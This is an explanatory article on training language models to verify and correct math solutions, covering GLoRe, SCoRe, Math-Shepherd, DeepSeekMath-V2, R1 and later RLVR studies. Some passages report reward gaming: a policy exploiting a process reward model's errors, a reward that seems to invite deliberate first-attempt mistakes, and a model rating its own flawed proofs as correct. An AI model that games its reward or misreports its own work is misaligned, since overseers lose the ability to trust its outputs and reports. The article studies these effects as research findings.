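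Choosing when to correct mattered more than finding the error. When the ORM didn't make the final choice, global refinement of every draft improved overall accuracy by at most one point, and it made the 7B model worse. The 13B student was wrong on 47% of the problems, so fixing 28% of those should have added about 13 points. Since the actual gain was much smaller, the refiner must have made nearly a quarter of the correct drafts wrong. When the ORM chose among the draft and the two refinements, accuracy rose from 53% to 65%.

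A perfect chooser would have kept every right draft and taken every successful correction, for an accuracy of

$$0.53 + 0.41 \times 0.47 \approx 0.72$$

The ORM thus contributed about 12 of the 19 points available, and the SORM much less. If the ORM had located the errors instead, the same calculation gives about 71%, so the SORM's eight-point advantage in judging steps added little more than one point to the final result.

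Refinement also has to beat spending the same effort on new attempts. Huang and colleagues called for this comparison after finding that a debate between copies of GPT-3.5 scored 83.0% with nine responses, while a simple vote among nine independent responses scored 88.2%. On GSM8K, GLoRe scored roughly eight points higher than an ORM choosing among three fresh samples from the student. Fresh samples were much more competitive on SVAMP. This comparison equalizes the number of solutions but not the total compute, since GLoRe also needs a SORM, a refiner and eight continuations for every labeled step.

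With 96 samples from the same 13B student, voting reached 59% and choosing by ORM reached 71%. GLoRe's 65% is a good result for only three solutions, but choosing by ORM, the older method, is more accurate for anyone who can generate 96 samples.

### A single model that corrects itself

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) cited GLoRe as an approach that needs a separate refiner, and instead trained one model to answer a question and then revise its answer. Before this training, revision lowered the score of their model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, from 52.6% to 41.4% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

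Ordinary reinforcement learning again led the model to copy its first answer. On the training problems, a model can earn full reward either by learning to correct its mistakes or by making its first answer as good as possible and then repeating it. Both attempts improved during training, but the gap between them didn't grow. Fine-tuning on successful corrections also taught the model to fix the old model's mistakes, and it got worse at fixing its own.

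Their method, SCoRe, has two stages. The first rewards only the second attempt, while a strong KL penalty keeps the first attempt close to the original model's. The model can't raise its reward by improving its first answer, so it has to learn to make useful changes. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for progress:

$$r_1 + r_2 + \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is ideally above 1. If α is 2, the reward is 3 for correcting a wrong answer, 2 for being right twice and −1 for changing a right answer to a wrong one. First-attempt accuracy rose to 60.0%, even though this reward seems to encourage deliberate mistakes on the first attempt. Second-attempt accuracy reached 64.4%, with the model correcting a wrong answer on 5.8% of the problems and changing a right answer to a wrong one on 1.4%.

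The bonus can't fully explain this success, since GLoRe's failed PPO run used the same difference, r₂ − r₁, as its entire reward. Removing the bonus from SCoRe cut the gain between attempts from 4.4 points to 2.6, and removing the first stage cut it to 2.2, so the model could still correct itself to some extent in both cases. SCoRe's stronger starting model may account for part of the difference. With 32 solutions per problem, voting over 16 SCoRe answers and their revisions added 10.5 points, compared with 7.4 for voting over independent answers.

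Kumar and colleagues also replaced reinforcement learning in the second stage with a method close to expert iteration, and final accuracy fell to 58.4%. They contrasted this with the Meta group's finding that the two approaches performed similarly when a model answers only once. They explained, plausibly, that a model can easily learn the wrong behavior when it is trained to self-correct, so training on its current mistakes matters more.

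### Step labels on harder problems

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), which the Meta researchers described as concurrent work, independently used the same labeling rule as the SORM. Wang and colleagues had a separate model complete each solution eight times from every step, and counted the step as good if any completion was right. They used the resulting reward model to choose among solutions and to reward steps during PPO, but not to guide corrections.

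When they checked the labels against 160 hand-labeled steps from GSM8K, the labels were 86% accurate with four completions. Accuracy fell with more completions, because extra tries give more chances to reach the right answer from a wrong step. GLoRe's 94% may be partly due to its check that continuations use the earlier results, but the two studies used different models and steps, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

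In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) from Alibaba's Qwen team tested the rule on much harder problems. They trained reward models on labels from three sources: sampling, a large language model acting as a judge, and people. They then measured how well each model found the first error in a solution or recognized that there was none. The scores combine accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions.

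| Source of step labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling (any of eight) | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 |
| Language model as judge | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 |
| People | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |

Sampled labels gave the best results on GSM8K, the benchmark GLoRe used, but were far behind on olympiad problems. Zhang and colleagues blamed the practice of judging a step by what happens later. On hard problems, a model more often reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning, which makes bad steps look good. Good steps probably also look bad more often, because all eight attempts to continue from them are more likely to fail. Consistent with this, their model trained on sampled labels recognized only 41% of the flawless solutions on OlympiadBench, compared with 87% for the one trained on human labels. However, a model trained on the published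 Math-Shepherd labels recognized 94% of the flawless solutions but found the error in only 7% of the flawed ones.

Requiring more of the eight completions to succeed made the results worse, so the any-of-eight rule was not the weak point. It helped to keep only the solutions where sampling and the language model judge agreed on the location of the error. This left about 40% of the data, but a model trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. The researchers credited their sampling method to Math-Shepherd. *R-PRM* (2025) likewise described sampled labels as expensive, biased and noisy, and good step-level data as still scarce.

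### Verifying and refining whole proofs

By 2025, developers were applying the same division between judging and correcting to proofs, which often have no final answer to check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek found that when they asked their proof-writing model to assess its own proofs, it tended to call them correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws.

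They trained that verifier on proofs that experts had scored 0, 0.5 or 1. Unlike the SORM, it writes out its criticisms, so it could give a flawed proof the right score for invented reasons. Another model checks whether the criticisms are real. The researchers then rewarded the proof-writing model for good proofs, with a weight of 0.76, and for honest self-assessment, with a weight of 0.24. If the model writes a worthless proof, it receives 0.24 for rating it worthless with a sound explanation, and nothing for rating it perfect. In GLoRe's PPO run, by contrast, the refiner received zero for leaving a draft unchanged, whether the draft was right or wrong.

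For the hardest problems, the system starts with 64 proofs, assesses each one 64 times and rewrites the best proofs in response to the criticisms, for up to 16 rounds. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Shao and colleagues don't cite GLoRe, so the similar design isn't evidence that GLoRe influenced their work.

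Extra samples make the SORM's labels more lenient, because a step is accepted if any continuation succeeds, but they make DeepSeek's automatic labels stricter, because a proof gets full marks only if no assessment finds a confirmed flaw. The stricter rule suits proofs better, since a single real gap invalidates a proof. In late 2026, *BiVerify* continued work on checking and correcting mathematical solutions by combining backward and forward verification.

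## Did the reinforcement learning findings hold for later reasoning models?

The 2024 comparison of algorithms had a modest reception. *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training* (2025) cites it as a paper from the AI for Math workshop at the machine learning conference ICML 2024. In its news report *How exploration could help with reasoning in language models*, The Decoder focused on the lack of exploration and guessed that OpenAI would work on the problem in a project called Q*. Havrilla also discussed exploration and creativity in an April 2024 episode of the TWIML AI podcast, *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning with Alexander Havrilla*.

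In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI published few details about o1's training, so the best-documented comparison is with R1, which DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

### How DeepSeek trained R1

The closest parallel to the Meta experiments is R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning. It started from a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, about fifty times as many as the larger Llama 2 model in the Meta study. The reward came from simple rules that checked the final answer and whether the model had put its reasoning between the required tags. Researchers now call this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and Meta's sparse reward was of the same kind.

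The algorithm was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek had introduced in early 2024. It keeps PPO's clipped updates but drops the value model, which in PPO is often as large as the policy. Instead, the policy answers each question several times, and GRPO compares each answer's reward r_i with the rewards of the whole group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

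If one of four answers is right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong answer gets about −0.6. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. If all four answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

R1-Zero's average accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% (77.9% in a later version of the paper). Its solutions grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to recheck its steps and try other approaches. In one example, it stops partway through an equation, writes "Wait, wait" and starts again from the beginning. GLoRe needed separate models to decide when and where to correct a draft, but R1-Zero learned to do both within a single solution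 while being rewarded only for its answer and format.

DeepSeek's researchers acknowledged that the base model's pretraining data included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, which may have given it an advantage before reinforcement learning began. To check whether this mattered, they ran the same kind of training on Qwen2-Math-7B, a model released before o1. It reached 22.3% on the AIME, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary chat version of the model, so exposure to o1's style of reasoning can't fully explain the improvement.

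Training R1 itself was more complicated. The researchers first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of long reasoning, then used reinforcement learning. Next they sampled solutions from the resulting model, kept the good ones, and retrained the base model on these solutions and other data before a final round of reinforcement learning. The middle stage is essentially a round of expert iteration, including the return to the base model that Havrilla and colleagues had found crucial.

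DeepSeek described R1-Zero as the first open research to show that a model could learn to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without SFT. That claim is debatable, because the Meta group had reported large gains on GSM8K without SFT ten months earlier. However, the Meta demonstration was much smaller and less pure, because the prompt contained two worked examples and Havrilla and colleagues described their starting models as "instruction-tuned" in one place and pretrained in others.

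There is no sign that the Meta work influenced R1. The R1 paper cites neither the 2024 comparison nor GLoRe, though it does cite the earlier DeepMind study of step rewards and Kumar and colleagues' work on self-correction. R1's influence is much clearer. A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* called it "quite influential", and *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes GRPO as the de facto standard for RLVR.

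### Is expert iteration still competitive?

When DeepSeek's researchers compared GRPO with PPO on the MATH competition problems, PPO was far behind with its λ setting at the usual value of 0.95, but nearly caught up with λ at 1.0. This setting controls how much PPO relies on its value model's predictions for later parts of the solution. At 1.0, the advantage is just the final reward minus the predicted reward. One setting can therefore matter more than the choice between the two algorithms, and GRPO's popularity doesn't show that it works better than the alternatives.

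*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) came closest to repeating the Meta comparison. Its simplest method, RAFT, is a form of expert iteration. The model writes four solutions to each of 1,024 problems, trains on the correct ones and moves on to a new batch. Unlike the Meta version, RAFT continues from the current model each time. RAFT++ adds PPO's probability ratio and clipping, and Reinforce is roughly PPO without the value model. The researchers tuned each method separately and averaged the scores over three sets of mathematics problems.

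| Method | Uses wrong solutions? | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | No | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Reinforce | Yes | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT almost tied with PPO on the Qwen model, and RAFT++ almost tied with GRPO. These results are close to the Meta group's, although the later work used harder problems and much better models. Expert iteration is no longer the best method, but the differences between methods are small compared with the improvement from any of them.

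RAFT and RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but GRPO overtook them after their entropy dropped, meaning that the models increasingly concentrated their probability on a few tokens. Xiong and colleagues also tested why GRPO did better than Reinforce. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards made little difference. Most of GRPO's advantage came from ignoring problems where every solution was wrong, because training on those problems harmed Reinforce. They concluded that the choice of samples matters more than the design of the algorithm.

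Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) reported a result less favorable to expert iteration in *VinePPO*. They suspected that a poor value model was limiting PPO's performance, so they replaced the value model with sampling. The policy generates nine continuations from each step of a solution, and their average reward becomes the estimated value of that step. GLoRe's step labels came from the same kind of sampling, except that one success out of eight was enough for a positive label.

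The researchers compared VinePPO with PPO, GRPO, expert iteration and other methods on GSM8K and MATH, using models with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. VinePPO had the highest accuracy in every case, with a bigger lead on the harder MATH problems, while expert iteration overfitted its training data. Every method trained on 64 solutions per question, but VinePPO also generated extra continuations that this count leaves out, so running time is a fairer measure of computation. On MATH, VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy 3.0 times faster with the small model and 1.5 times faster with the large one.

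When the researchers tested whether the value model preferred the best of five possible next steps, it did little better than chance for most of the training. The usual statistical measure of fit wouldn't have revealed this problem, because the model looked well trained by that measure.

If Meta's PPO had the same weakness, it may have failed to beat expert iteration in 2024 partly because it was bad at identifying which steps had helped. That would also weaken the idea that dense rewards added little because PPO's value estimates were already spreading credit over the steps. The near-tie is a sound finding about ordinary PPO, but a better version of the algorithm can outperform expert iteration.

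### Step rewards and wrong answers

DeepSeek's experience supports the Meta finding that a reward for the final answer is enough for large gains. Its researchers tried process reward models and gave them up. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether one was correct. The policy also learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes, and retraining the reward model took a lot of compute. They still found such models good for choosing among finished solutions, which was also the source of most of GLoRe's benefit. But they published no scores for these attempts and cautioned that their failure didn't rule the approach out.

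The later evidence favors assigning credit to individual reasoning steps more than it favors training a separate model to judge them. Although VinePPO does better by giving each step its own credit, it still relies only on the answer key, using extra sampling to estimate which steps made a right answer more likely. A process reward model adds a separately trained model that makes its own errors.

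Higher accuracy also doesn't guarantee that a model's written reasoning is sound or even necessary. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026), researchers cut off a model's reasoning at progressively earlier points to see whether its answer changed. They also gave the reasoning to a second model to see whether it led clearly to one answer. Rewarding correct answers didn't ensure that the reasoning affected the answer or led clearly to one, so the researchers tried adding rewards for both. People who want to check a model's reasoning as well as its answers may still need more than the sparse reward.

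The 2024 finding about failed attempts has held up least well. Return-conditioned training on steps labeled GOOD and BAD had done worse than expert iteration, which suggested that models could learn little from wrong solutions. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025), which cites the Meta comparison, found instead that training models only on wrong answers, by making those answers less likely, improved their results whether they had one attempt at a problem or hundreds. Training only on right answers improved accuracy on the first attempt but reduced it over many attempts, because the solutions became too similar.

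The pencil problem shows how this can work. Of the model's 96 solutions, 30 gave the correct answer of 36, 60 gave 57, and six gave other numbers. Suppose training cuts the number of solutions giving 57 from 60 to 12, and the lost probability goes to the other answers in proportion to how common they already were. The model would then be right about 70 times out of 96, even though it never trained on a correct solution.

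The Meta method relied on the model to learn what the labels meant, whereas negative reinforcement makes bad solutions rarer. The two results are therefore compatible, since the 2024 experiment tested one way to use wrong answers, and it worked poorly. However, Xiong and colleagues found that training the model away from wrong answers did harm when it had produced no right answer to the same problem.

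### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Havrilla and colleagues had suspected that their models were mostly getting better at choosing solutions they could already produce. In 2025, Yue and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* by comparing newer models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models solved more problems when both had many attempts.

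Cobbe and colleagues had seen a similar split during fine-tuning. This can happen if, for example, a base model solves problem A on 30% of its attempts and problem B on 1%, and training raises A to 90% but lowers B to zero. Average accuracy on one attempt rises from 15.5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves A and has a 92% chance of solving B, while the trained model can solve only A.

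Yue and colleagues also found that six RLVR algorithms performed about equally well, much like those in the Meta comparison. Distillation from a stronger model, they found, could add abilities that RLVR didn't. DeepSeek saw a similar advantage for distillation. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 47.0% on the AIME after large-scale reinforcement learning, compared with 72.6% after training on R1's solutions.

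Meta's 2024 finding that reinforcement learning improved both maj@1 and pass@96 does not carry over well. In later tests, the equivalent of pass@96 often stayed flat or fell. Differences between the base models probably explain much of this. Llama 2 was weak at these problems, so it could improve a lot at any number of attempts. Newer base models already solve many more problems when given enough attempts, so they have less room to improve and more room to decline.

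One of the two main objections to Yue and colleagues' conclusion is that a score over hundreds of attempts counts lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would hit the right one within 256 tries about 23% of the time. When Wen and colleagues counted a solution only if its reasoning was also correct, they found that RLVR did improve the models. This objection is serious for the mathematics results but less so for the programming results, because a program is very unlikely to pass its tests by luck.

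The other objection is that the training was too short or too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for over 2,000 steps on many kinds of tasks, and periodically reset the reference model that limits how far the policy can move. The trained model outperformed the starting model across a wide range of attempt counts, and solved some problems that the starting model never solved. The gains were largest where the starting model was weak. Because the starting model had already learned from R1's solutions through distillation, the result shows that long training can extend what a small model can solve, but it is weaker evidence of what a large base model can discover unaided.

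*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that ordinary RLVR is limited because it has no successes to reinforce on the hardest problems. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has less than a 0.1% chance of solving it in eight tries. Training therefore gets the least signal from the problems that most require new ideas. The paper proposes a curriculum to bridge this gap and argues that, with this kind of outside structure, a model can go beyond its original range.

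DeepSeek's failures fit this account. Its early attempts with a 7-billion- and a 16-billion-parameter model did not meaningfully improve performance on the AIME, and the models began to repeat themselves as their solutions got longer. Larger base models improved a great deal under the same approach, presumably because they succeeded often enough to learn. Falling entropy worsens the problem. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) describes how rapid early convergence leaves a model overconfident and less able to explore, which is close to what the Meta group suspected when its own runs converged quickly.

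DeepSeek's researchers also found that SFT can hinder exploration, because human solutions often omit the checking and reconsidering that help a model most. Havrilla and colleagues had likewise reported, in a smaller study, that extra SFT narrowed the range of solutions.

The dispute has narrowed since 2025. Standard RLVR often makes existing abilities more reliable without adding many new ones, but it is still unclear how far longer training, better curricula and more varied problems can change that. R1-Zero's rise on the AIME can't show whether training added new abilities, because a model that starts at 15.6% may already be able to solve far more of the problems occasionally.

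AI systems proved open mathematical conjectures in 2026, so they can find solutions that no one had found before. But these systems combine pretraining, reinforcement learning and a great deal of computation at the time of use, and a finished proof doesn't show how much each contributed.

### What the Meta researchers did next

In the 2025 thesis, Havrilla still considers exploration a bottleneck, including for the newer "thinking" models that reason at length before answering.

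Havrilla and colleagues next tried varying the problems. In *SPARQ* (2025), they had a single model write new mathematics problems and attempt each one repeatedly, and used the share of successful attempts to estimate its difficulty. They searched for new problems with a quality-diversity algorithm, an evolutionary method that keeps a collection of good but different results. From 7,500 starting problems they produced over 20 million problems with solutions. Fine-tuning the same model on a selection filtered by difficulty improved its performance by up to 24% in relative terms. Harder problems helped most on tests similar to the training data, while more varied ones helped on unfamiliar tests. By contrast, the questions the group generated in 2024 had lowered accuracy.

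Havrilla and Raileanu have both since moved to Google DeepMind.
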